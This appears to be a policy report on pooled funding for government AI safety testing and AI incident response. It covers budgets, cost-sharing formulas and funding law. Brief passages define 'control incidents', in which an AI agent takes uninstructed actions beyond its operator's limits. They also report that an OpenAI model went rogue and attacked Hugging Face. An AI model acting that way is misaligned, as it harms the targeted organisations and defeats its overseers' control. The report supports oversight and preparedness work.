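# Pooled, time-limited public funding for AI safety evaluation and incident response

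## What is being funded and what it costs

Governments in several countries now test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They are also starting to prepare for incidents in which an AI system causes serious harm. Both jobs need scarce specialists and costly equipment, and several agencies within one government tend to need them at once. For example, a cybersecurity agency, an energy department with nuclear expertise and a standards body may all want to know what the same new model can do. One option is for the agencies to share the cost of the specialists and equipment for a fixed number of years.

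A pooled fund is money or staff that two or more bodies, called contributors, combine and use together for a common purpose. The one that holds the money and answers for the spending is the lead agency. Contributors can give cash or in-kind contributions of staff, computing time or data. Time-limited funding has an end date set from the start and stops then unless it is renewed.

Every such scheme has to settle who pays, who does the work, who decides, and when it ends. Different agencies can pay, test and decide. An agency that pays a third of the cost may do none of the testing, and a lead agency may run the laboratory but have little say over which models it tests first.

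The American testing centre is a partial example. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. It opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Its main funding comes from Congress through NIST's budget, which is renewed every year. The Technology Modernization Fund, which advances money to agencies for technology projects, added a one-off $10 million. The Commerce Department is formally in charge, but the centre's duties include evaluations alongside the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, according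 to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### Testing a model

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Judging whether a model's answer would help a real attacker requires expertise in the relevant field, so a testing body needs biologists, chemists and professional hackers as well as machine-learning engineers. They use test suites, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one.

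Running a suite takes a lot of work. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has costed the American centre, evaluators have to try different set-ups to find a model's best performance, because its score depends on its scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and organizes its work. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model reached a right answer by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty.

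The testers also need access to the model itself, often in a form that the public never gets. In May 2026 CAISI, as it was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow government testing before release, including in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. An unreleased model without safeguards is an obvious target for theft, so secure access adds the cost of protected computers, security-cleared staff and people to guard both.

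### Responding to an incident

Incident response means detecting, containing, repairing and learning from harm caused by or through an AI system. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes it from two similarly named activities: information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, and incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. An agency can fund both without making anyone responsible for stopping the harm.

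What that job involves is clearer since October 2026, when NIST issued voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend the country's critical infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides the work into five stages:

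- Prepare: restrict what an AI system can reach, agree on severity scores, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report trouble.
- Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors themselves work.
- Respond: preserve the evidence and shut the activity down.
- Recover: verify that containment holds before anyone restarts the system.
- Report: tell the affected parties, the government and the public.

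The guidance covers what the three agencies call control incidents. In a control incident, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by acting on its own) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent into acting, because the trick counts as an instruction. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A case that appears to meet the definition of a control incident came up in Congress in July 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools.

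The intended audience includes organizations that evaluate highly capable agents as well as those that train them. Before it offers help to anyone else, a government laboratory therefore needs people who can shut down its own experiments. A response team is awkward to budget for because the duty staff who take reports at night cost about the same in a quiet year as in a bad one.

### Present budgets

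Sources differ on whether CAISI's annual funding is $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, so the centre could receive less. FedScoop reports the same sum for each of the previous two years. NIST's budget documents list the centre's base funding as $11 million. IFP reaches $15 million by adding half of the Technology Modernization Fund money, which covered fiscal 2025 and 2026.

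For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists this as a $16 million increase over a base of $11 million. About two months later, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) showed the same request as $28 million. The extra $1 million probably reflects a different base. Funding for NIST's whole AI programme would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million in 2026 to $73.0 million, but $0.9 million of that is an inflation adjustment, which the formal submission counts in the base.

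The slides put the House's version of the 2027 budget at $725.4 million for all of NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration requested, and have no separate line for the centre. In November the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, which also reported that the centre had no permanent head.

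US Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, would give the centre a firmer legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. It would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and the substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require it to be established within 60 days of enactment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. An authorization permits a programme to run, but Congress must appropriate the money separately and often grants less than it has authorized. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, puts the six-year total at $120 million and notes that the centre's section would lapse five years after enactment. If the president signed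 the bill in early 2027, that section would lapse partway through fiscal 2032, the last year of authorized funding.

Obernolte considers $20 million "insufficient". When the committee took up the bill in June, he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. The committee unanimously approved the bill at $20 million, and its chairman promised to revisit the number. At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year". That figure is one sponsor's estimate. Neither account of his remarks includes an itemized budget for it, and it has not been put to a vote.

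Britain spends far more. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that does similar work, received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a September 2026 opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper. The £240 million must cover several years, since it is more than three and a half times the annual budget. A newspaper column is weak evidence for a government budget, but the Associated Press separately puts CAISSI's allocation at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget near $80 million, in the same range as the column's annual figure. According to IFP, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total public spending.

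### Two costings of the American centre

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed $59.2 million a year for the centre. In 2026 IFP, another think tank, published estimates for two versions, $26 million for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one.

Egan and colleagues base their budget on a proposed staff of 100. Of these, 35 would be subject experts: ten in cybersecurity, ten in biology, ten to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five to follow other risks from foreign adversaries. Another 20 would be general evaluation and AI scientists, and ten would handle information security. The remaining 35 would be leaders, liaison staff, lawyers, operations staff and staff listed as "other". Each person would cost $342,000 a year, which covers a $190,000 salary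 plus 30 per cent of that salary for benefits such as insurance and pensions and 50 per cent for indirect costs. The budget adds $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing, to the $34.2 million for staff.

IFP took the duties that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary had given the centre and sorted them into four streams of work. In the equipped version, the streams cost $3.5 million for bringing AI expertise into government, $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests, and $10.2 million for spreading the findings and dealing with industry and foreign partners. Each person costs about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 and again a multiplier of 1.8, which IFP took from the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries in NIST's accounts.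 IFP then adds support staff and a further 10 per cent for overhead, and on top of that subtotal 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing.

At that cost per person, the four streams would employ about 150 people. IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would bring the number to between 165 and 175. Working backwards from the $84 million total using the percentages gives about 185. The right-hand column below uses that backward calculation, so its figures are approximate except for the salary, the multiplier, the cost per person and the total.

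| Item | Egan and colleagues | IFP, equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | about 185 |
| Salary × multiplier | $190,000 × 1.8 | $195,200 × 1.8 |
| Cost per person | $342,000 | about $350,000 |
| Staff costs | $34.2 million | $65 million |
| Further overhead | none | $6.5 million |
| Contracts, grants and similar | $20 million | $7 million |
| Computing | $5 million (8.4% of total) | $5.7 million (6.8% of total) |
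| Total | $59.2 million | $84 million |

The IFP and CNAS totals differ mainly because of headcount, since their costs per person and for computing are nearly the same. IFP budgets about $37 million more than CNAS for staff and overhead, but $13 million less for contracts. Some of the remaining gap depends on whether the centre employs people or contracts them. The $20 million that Egan and colleagues set aside for contracts, grants, events and travel would buy 58 more person-years of work if all of it went on outside specialists at $342,000 each. IFP may also be counting some overhead twice, since its multiplier already includes NIST's internal operating costs before adding a further 10 per cent.

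Some of the gap reflects a difference in ambition. IFP's equipped centre would work with the Pentagon's research agency, run hackathons and help set up a national exchange for reports of AI-enabled attacks. It would also have nearly 30 people working on outreach, compared with ten liaison posts in Egan and colleagues' proposal. But IFP assigns few staff to general tests of ability because it says industry already does those well. Both groups leave out money that other agencies would spend. IFP expects the Energy and Homeland Security departments to help build the chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and says this could reduce the staff the centre needs, but the cost of that help would fall on those departments' budgets.

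The computing figures are the least reliable part of both estimates. One is a flat $5 million, and the other is a fixed percentage of staff and overhead costs. Neither is based on the number of models to test, the number of runs per test and the price of a run, which will determine the actual cost.

NIST's request for 2027 is a useful check on the think tanks' estimates because it is a real government budget that lists grades and salaries. The $16 million increase would create 34 posts at an average salary of about $145,500, a quarter below what either think tank assumes. Even the best-paid posts pay $169,279. Dividing the whole increase by the number of posts gives about $470,000 each. The same calculation gives $592,000 for Egan and colleagues and between about $450,000 and $510,000 for IFP's equipped centre, so the estimates are at least of the right order of magnitude.

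NIST may not be able to fill the posts at those salaries. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the experts who do this testing could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". IFP thinks team leaders would have to earn more than the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

### What the money buys once and what it buys every year

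Most of the cost recurs. Equipment accounts for $1.8 million of NIST's $16 million request. Pay and benefits account for $5.1 million, even with NIST's assumption that a quarter of the new posts' working time will go unfilled in the first year. Research contracts and other outside services take roughly another $5 million. Each new model needs another round of testing, which requires more computing time and people to read the results. NIST plans to publish eight testing reports in 2027 if it gets the increase and four if it does not. By 2030, those numbers would rise to twelve and five.

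The best candidates for one-off spending are secure rooms, computers and the first version of each test suite. IFP makes the strong claim that the tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the centre can hire its engineers early and later move them to running the tests. This matters because developing evaluations and standards is the largest of IFP's four streams, at close to half of the $52 million total. A fund with an end date could reasonably pay for a short period of construction, but would be a poor fit for a payroll that never shrinks.

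The record of public AI tests makes the claim doubtful. Egan and colleagues report that on one set of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 36 per cent in 2023, its o1 model beat the human experts with 77 per cent in 2024, and GPT-5 reached 85 per cent in 2025. Once every leading model does well on a test, it can't be used to judge which of them is more dangerous. It can still be used to flag when a new model crosses a set threshold, and a suite that looks for hidden backdoors or checks whether safeguards hold may stay useful longer than one that measures knowledge. But IFP describes tests for backdoors and for resistance to attack as an open research problem, which seems to call for a standing research group more than a one-off project. It seems safer to budget for test development as a yearly cost that may fall somewhat after the first wave of tests.

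Access to models has already been more than a one-time expense, because the centre had to renegotiate its earlier agreements with developers to match new instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan.

### The missing money for incident response

Very little in either costing would pay for a response team. The AI Action Plan, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for building AI into the government's existing plans for handling incidents, but IFP covers incident response mainly as standards work. Only the $84 million centre, not the $26 million one, could write AI incidents into industry standards, and it would also help with the exchange for attack reports. Neither version has a budget line for duty staff, drills or emergency computing.

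Egan and colleagues name incident response as one of three capacities they want the government to build. They propose updated response manuals at CISA, regular exercises with AI companies, and a permanent board to investigate major AI incidents, but their $59.2 million estimate covers none of these. The omission is reasonable, because their appendix prices one centre and most of these jobs would fall to other agencies. Still, the full cost of being prepared would be well above $59.2 million. The board's predecessor, a review body for cyber incidents, completed three major investigations in about three years, a pace Egan and colleagues blame partly on part-time members and limited resources.

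NIST's own plans are similar. Judging by their titles, none of the 34 new posts is for an incident responder. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency next intends to revise its core guidance, publish separate advice on autonomous agents, and bring together a community of practitioners for workshops and exercises. This work is useful and fairly cheap, but it leaves incident response to organizations that already have a team. For much of the federal government that means CISA, which, according to MeriTalk, has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 and would lose a further $707 million under the administration's 2027 budget request.

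## What agencies save by pooling and how to divide the bill

Agencies can save money in two ways by sharing test suites and response teams. A test suite costs the same to build whether one agency uses it or ten, so each extra user lowers the cost per agency. A response team can help only one agency at a time, but incidents rarely strike every agency in the same month, so an idle team at one agency can help a busy one.

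Agencies that rely on one set of tests share its blind spots, and shared teams run short if a single cause affects every agency at once. Each contributor would also rather the others paid, and a poorly chosen formula for dividing the bill can drive out an agency that would have gained by staying in the pool.

### Building a test suite once

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that creating GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, cost $566,296. The estimate assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews of each task and 109 minutes per review, at the occupation's average wage. That comes to about 12,000 hours at $47 an hour. The estimate leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, so the real cost was probably higher. Specialists who build tests for dangerous abilities cost more per hour.

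Many suites also need a human baseline, a record of how long skilled people take on the same tasks. Suppose a suite has fifty tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and two people attempt each one. That uses 3,200 hours. At the $342,000 a year that Egan and colleagues allow per person, and 2,000 working hours a year, the baseline alone would cost about $550,000.

Running a finished suite is cheaper, though the cost depends heavily on the model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, puts the cost of one full run at about $285 for Hunyuan hy4, a Chinese model, and $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate. The higher figure is roughly the monthly cost of one specialist.

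One run is rarely enough, because an AI agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, cites a test on which performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when agents had to be consistent over eight runs. It estimates that eight repetitions would raise the cost of comparing nine models on nine tests from $40,000 to about $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen, even though the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen dramatically.

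To see where the savings come from, suppose four agencies each want to test ten models in a year, using a suite that costs $2 million to build and $30,000 to run on each model.

- If each agency builds and runs its own suite, the four spend $9.2 million.
- If they share the suite but each runs it separately, they spend $3.2 million.
- If they share the results as well, they spend $2.3 million.

Most of the saving comes from building the suite once. Sharing results saves less, but that saving grows with the number of models and repetitions.

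Agencies that share results also need to share how they ran the test. Meta's LLaMA 65B model has two reported scores on the same general-knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the evaluation harness, the software that feeds questions to a model and scores its answers. An agency that can't see how another agency ran a test has good reason to pay for the test again. Batzner and colleagues offer a common format that records the settings along with the score, and they have used it to collect results from 2,273 benchmarks. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that CAISI has adopted the format and that a grant is paying for a public dashboard built on it. The grant is $63,000, a small sum compared with the cost of a suite.

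The Hugging Face article's figures show that using an expensive result twice halves its cost, while running only the most informative tasks cuts the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Shortening saves far more on simple question-and-answer tests. These figures don't support the article's claim that using each expensive result twice would save more than every technique for shortening tests combined. Agencies can both reuse results and shorten tests.

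A suite also becomes less useful as models improve. In January 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. By its February progress report, METR described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the top of its range. Agencies that share a suite would therefore have to build it once per generation of models, not just once. This strengthens the case for sharing, since four agencies working alone would each have to rebuild.

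### Sharing response teams

Pooling reduces the number of response teams agencies need because a busy month at one agency tends to be offset by quieter months at others. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each of four agencies averages two incidents a month, and that each incident occupies one team for the whole month. If incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly *k* incidents in a month is λ^k e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the monthly average.

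An agency that averages two incidents a month has none in about 14 per cent of months and five or more in about 5 per cent. Five teams would be enough in 98.3 per cent of months and six in 99.5 per cent. To be covered in at least 99 per cent of months, an agency therefore needs six teams, and four agencies acting alone need 24.

Together the four agencies face an average of eight incidents a month. Fourteen teams would be enough in 98.3 per cent of months and 15 in 99.2 per cent, so the pool needs only 15. Pooling reduces the number of teams needed because a bad month at one agency usually coincides with an ordinary or quiet month at the others. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures how far the count typically strays from its average, is the square root of that average, so four times as many incidents bring only twice as much variation. The separate agencies keep 16 teams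 beyond their average need, compared with seven for the pool.

The pool of 15 teams also has enough teams slightly more often than the four agencies do separately. When each agency keeps six teams of its own, all four have enough in about 98.2 per cent of months.

Pooling saves nothing if the incidents share one cause and each hits all four agencies at once. A month with six incidents at one agency then has six at each of the others, and the need returns to 24. The saving shrinks quickly as the share of incidents that hit all four agencies rises. In the table, each agency always averages two incidents a month, and only that share changes.

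| Share of incidents that strike all four agencies | Teams needed separately | Teams needed in the pool | Teams saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| A quarter | 24 | 19 | 5 |
| Half | 24 | 21 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Some AI incidents probably affect one agency, and others many at once. If an agency gives an AI agent too much access to its files, or an employee trusts a wrong answer, the problem stays within that agency. But agencies often buy the same few models, and a flaw in one of them, or a newly discovered way around its safeguards, affects every customer at about the same time. Buying from different developers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models overlap more. The study looked at wrong answers, not incidents, so it is only indirect evidence,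 but it suggests that a weakness in one leading model may well exist in its competitors.

The most severe incidents would strain a pool even if they began at a single agency. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 government capabilities, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power, against a set of crisis scenarios. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system needed 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute for any of them. Biological scenarios needed few. The exact numbers mean little, because the study was a pilot with at most two ratings per capability, and the research team did the rating itself. The study also measured the demands of a single crisis, not how often several agencies have crises at once. But a single crisis can occupy most of a pool's teams, which has much the same effect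 as several crises at once.

It seems reasonable to treat everyday incidents as mostly independent and the worst ones as shared. In the example, a permanent staff of 15 teams would be sound for the everyday load, with a reserve fund to pay for extra help in a widespread emergency. Even then, the agencies might not need all 24 teams, because if four agencies share a flaw, one team can diagnose it for all of them, though each agency would still need its own clean-up.

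The calculated saving also depends on any team being able to work at any agency. A team without the right security clearance, or one that has never seen an agency's computer systems, can't be counted as cover for that agency. Joint drills and advance clearances cost money, and a budget that leaves them out will overstate the saving.

### What a second evaluator is worth

The strongest reason not to pool evaluation is that duplicated work can catch mistakes. If two evaluators each miss a dangerous ability 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A single shared evaluator of the same quality would miss it 20 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but the harm from missing five times as many dangers could easily outweigh the cost of a second laboratory.

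The advantage depends on the errors being independent. If ρ is the correlation between the two evaluators' errors, the chance that both miss the danger is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 12 per cent. At a correlation of 1, the second evaluator misses exactly what the first misses, so the chance is back to 20 per cent.

Researchers have good measurements of this problem for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine of them label about 1,000 items. The average correlation, ρ, between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives about 2.2 for this panel. In the two-evaluator example, a correlation of 0.39 would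 put the chance of a joint miss at about 10 per cent, so the second evaluator would cut the number of missed dangers by about half instead of four-fifths.

Human testing teams' errors may overlap more or less than those of AI judges. But the finding applies directly where teams use AI to grade long tests, as some benchmarks already do to save money. Two laboratories that use the same grader share its errors, even if their staff and budgets are separate. Choosing graders from different companies does not reliably fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

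A second evaluator is worth its cost if it can be expected to prevent enough harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 20 is dangerous and a second evaluation costs $1 million per model. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the second catches a danger that the first missed in 0.8 per cent of all tests (one-twentieth of 16 per cent), so it pays for itself if the average missed danger costs more than $125 million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the threshold rises to about $205 million. A large cyberattack or a biological incident could exceed either figure, but most models' failures would not come close.

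Duplication reduces misses only if officials act on an alarm from either evaluator. If they wait until both agree, two independent evaluators will miss 36 per cent of dangers, which is worse than having one. But acting on either alarm produces more false alarms. If each evaluator wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, together they will wrongly flag 19 per cent.

In favour of pooling, a shared evaluator with twice the budget should be better than either of the two it replaces. It would need to cut its miss rate from 20 per cent to 4 per cent to match two independent evaluators, which would be hard. It would need to reach only 10 per cent if the two evaluators' misses had a correlation of 0.39.

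The sensible compromise is for agencies to share the expensive resources, such as secure computers, model access and basic test suites, but still pay a small second team to examine the most dangerous abilities with its own methods. That team should write its own tests, choose its own graders and reach its conclusions before seeing the first team's, because otherwise its opinion would add little to theirs.

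### Why each agency would rather that others paid

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier can't keep anyone from using. Knowledge that a particular model can help build a biological weapon is close to a public good. A government could withhold the finding from an agency that hadn't contributed, but that would be foolish. Each agency therefore has a reason to free-ride, that is, to benefit while others pay. Batzner and colleagues see the same problem in evaluation infrastructure, which everyone needs and nobody has enough reason to build alone.

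A program can return far more than it costs and still attract little voluntary funding. The economist Scott Barrett describes one example, the campaign that eradicated smallpox, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The campaign needed about $98 million in international assistance over roughly ten years, and estimates put the benefit to the United States alone at $150 million every year. The United States could therefore have paid the whole international bill and recovered the money from one year's benefit. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". About a third of the assistance came from compulsory shares that the World Health Organization's members had voted for.

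How bad free-riding gets depends on how individual efforts combine. The usual assumption is that they add up, so every contribution counts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort matters. Vaccine discovery is an example, because one successful laboratory is enough for the whole world. With a weakest-link good, the smallest effort sets the level for everyone. Disease eradication is an example, because it fails if the disease survives in even one country.

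Hirshleifer showed that free-riding is worse for best-shot goods, where one excellent provider is enough and everyone can hope it will be somebody else. It is milder for weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the result, so an agency that cuts its own effort immediately lowers its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer found in laboratory experiments that people behave much as the theory predicts (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*).

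Protection can still be poor when free-riding is milder, as Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, each agent weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort. When only the best effort counts, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. When the weakest effort counts, the agent with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is. If agents' costs differ, adding more agents makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include an agent with high costs.

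Building a good test for biological risk is close to a best-shot good, because one excellent suite is worth more to a government than five mediocre ones. Free-riding is the main danger, so it makes sense to choose one provider and fix everyone's contribution in advance. In Varian's model, an agency that moves first can announce that it will pay nothing and leave the cost to whoever cares more, which suggests that agencies should also commit at the same time.

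Protecting an unreleased model is a weakest-link good. If five agencies have access to a version without safeguards, a thief needs to break into only the least secure of them. Containing an AI agent that spreads between connected networks is similar. The pool should therefore pay to bring the weakest member up to standard, even if that member contributes the least. Extra money for the best-defended agency does little good, and an equal grant to each agency is not much better. International agreements have used the same approach. Barrett describes how rich countries compensated poorer ones for the added cost of giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, so that joining the agreement left them no worse off.

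A legislature or budget office can order agencies within one government to pay into a pool, whereas countries contribute to an international pool only by consent. But an agency ordered to pay can still send its least useful staff or lobby to leave at the next budget, so a formula that members accept as fair is worth having even when payment is compulsory.

### Dividing the bill

In an invented example, three agencies need testing laboratories of different sizes. Building its own laboratory would cost the first agency $10 million, the second $16 million and the third $30 million. These amounts are the agencies' stand-alone costs. The largest laboratory can do everything the smaller ones can, so by sharing it the agencies need to spend only $30 million instead of $56 million. They have to decide how to divide the $26 million saving.

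Economists call this an airport problem. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves every smaller one, and the airport has to decide what each should pay. Littlechild and Owen (1973) found in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* that a simple rule for setting landing charges gives the same answer as the Shapley value, a general method from game theory for dividing the costs or gains of cooperation.

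The rule splits the runway into sections and divides the cost of each section equally among those who need it. For the laboratories it works as follows:

1. All three agencies need the first $10 million of capacity, so each pays $3.33 million.
2. The second and third agencies need another $6 million, so each of them pays a further $3 million.
3. Only the third agency needs the last $14 million, so it pays all of that.

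The first agency pays $3.33 million in total, the second $6.33 million and the third $20.33 million.

The Shapley value gives the same figures by a different method. The agencies join one at a time, each paying for the capacity it adds, and each agency's share is its average payment over all possible orders. The first agency pays $10 million if it joins before both others and nothing otherwise, because the building is already large enough. It joins before both others in two of the six possible orders, so its share is $20 million divided by six, or $3.33 million. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* showed that only this rule satisfies a short list of natural fairness conditions for runway costs.

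*Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys about a dozen cost-sharing rules. Its basic test is that no agency or group of agencies should pay more than it would spend building for itself. The table applies this test to seven rules, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Rule | First agency (alone: 10) | Second agency (alone: 16) | Third agency (alone: 30) | Who has reason to leave |
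|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3.33 | 6.33 | 20.33 | Nobody |
| Equal split | 10 | 10 | 10 | First and second together |
| By agency size, 60:30:10 | 18 | 9 | 3 | First |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 5.36 | 8.57 | 16.07 | Nobody |
| Equal savings | 1.33 | 7.33 | 21.33 | Nobody |
| Equal split, adjusted to pass the test | 8 | 8 | 14 | Nobody |
| Shapley, weighted by agency size | 6 | 7.50 | 16.50 | Nobody |

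Under the equal split, no single agency pays more than its stand-alone cost. But the first two agencies pay $20 million between them, and they could save $4 million by leaving together and sharing a $16 million laboratory. The adjusted version removes this incentive by charging those two $8 million each and the third agency the remaining $14 million.

A split by agency size does more damage. Here the largest agency needs the least testing, as a big benefits agency might. It would pay $18 million for capacity it could build itself for $10 million, so it leaves. The shared laboratory still costs $30 million, because the third agency's needs determine its size, and the remaining two agencies now divide the bill 30:10. The second agency's share rises from $9 million to $22.5 million, well above its stand-alone cost of $16 million, so it leaves too. All three agencies then build their own laboratories,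 and the government spends the full $56 million.

The division can still take account of agency size. Thomson describes a weighted version of the Shapley rule that divides each section of the cost in proportion to the users' weights. With weights of 60, 30 and 10, the first agency pays $6 million of the first $10 million and nothing beyond that. A large agency pays more than it would under the unweighted rule, but it never pays for capacity it doesn't need.

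Five of the seven rules pass the test, and the choice among them is partly a matter of taste. Dividing the bill in proportion to stand-alone cost is the easiest to explain. Equal savings is attractive if the agencies see the pool as a bargain between equals. Under the Shapley rule, every dollar on an agency's bill corresponds to capacity it asked for, so the bill is easy to defend to an auditor or a budget committee.

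All of these rules depend on knowing what each agency needs, and agencies can gain by understating their needs. Suppose the second agency claims to need only a $10 million laboratory. Under the Shapley rule, its bill falls from $6.33 million to $3.33 million, and the third agency's rises to $23.33 million. The pool builds the same $30 million laboratory either way, so the second agency can still use everything it wanted. To prevent this, the lead agency could limit each contributor to the services it paid for, or have an independent body estimate the needs.

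The test also assumes that an agency would otherwise build its own laboratory, but sometimes it would do without. An agency that values testing at $5 million won't willingly pay $6.33 million, even though that is far below its stand-alone cost of $16 million. And if the third agency would build its laboratory in any case and share the results, the other two can leave, pay nothing and still learn most of what they need. No formula can solve that problem, so either the pool has to offer contributors something extra, such as a say in which models to test first, or the government has to require them to pay.

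Real laboratories may not fit the runway model either. Equipment for testing biological risks doesn't help much with cybersecurity, so the largest laboratory won't always serve everyone. The general Shapley method can handle this, but it needs a cost estimate for every combination of agencies, which means seven estimates for three agencies and 1,023 for ten. A more practical approach is to split the budget, apply the runway model to the parts that fit it, such as secure computing, and charge specialized equipment to the agencies that use it. Each agency can also pay the running costs of the tests it orders.

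That would be a poor way to charge for response teams, because the main expense is keeping them ready and a fee per incident would discourage agencies from calling for help early. A fixed subscription suits them better. If incidents are independent, as in the earlier example, one agency needs six teams, two sharing need nine, three need 12 and four need 15, so each new member adds three teams instead of six. Because the four agencies face the same risk, each pays for 3.75 teams under the Shapley rule, less than it would pay alone or in a smaller group. If one agency's incidents tended to coincide with the others', the pool would need more teams to cover it, and its subscription should be higher.

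## How agencies legally put money into a common pot

Agencies that have agreed how to split a cost still need a lawful way to pay. In the United States, Congress gives each agency money for particular purposes, and officials can't simply pass it to another agency that needs it more. Five arrangements can address this. Congress can give the whole budget to one lead agency, or agencies can buy services from each other. A revolving fund can advance money and collect repayments. Congress can also let agencies transfer unspent money, and agencies can lend each other staff or equipment.

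The most dependable way to fund AI testing is probably to give the lead agency a direct budget for its permanent staff and have other agencies buy particular tests. The other routes are better suited to one-off or temporary needs.

### Why agencies can't pass the hat

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress and rules on whether it was lawful. It starts with the purpose rule, which says that an agency may spend an appropriation only on what Congress provided it for. Few appropriations list every permitted expense, so GAO uses a three-part test. The expense must have a logical relationship to the appropriation, no law may prohibit it, and no other appropriation may already provide for it. GAO applies this test in a decision reprinted in its *2023 Appropriations Law Forum* (2023).

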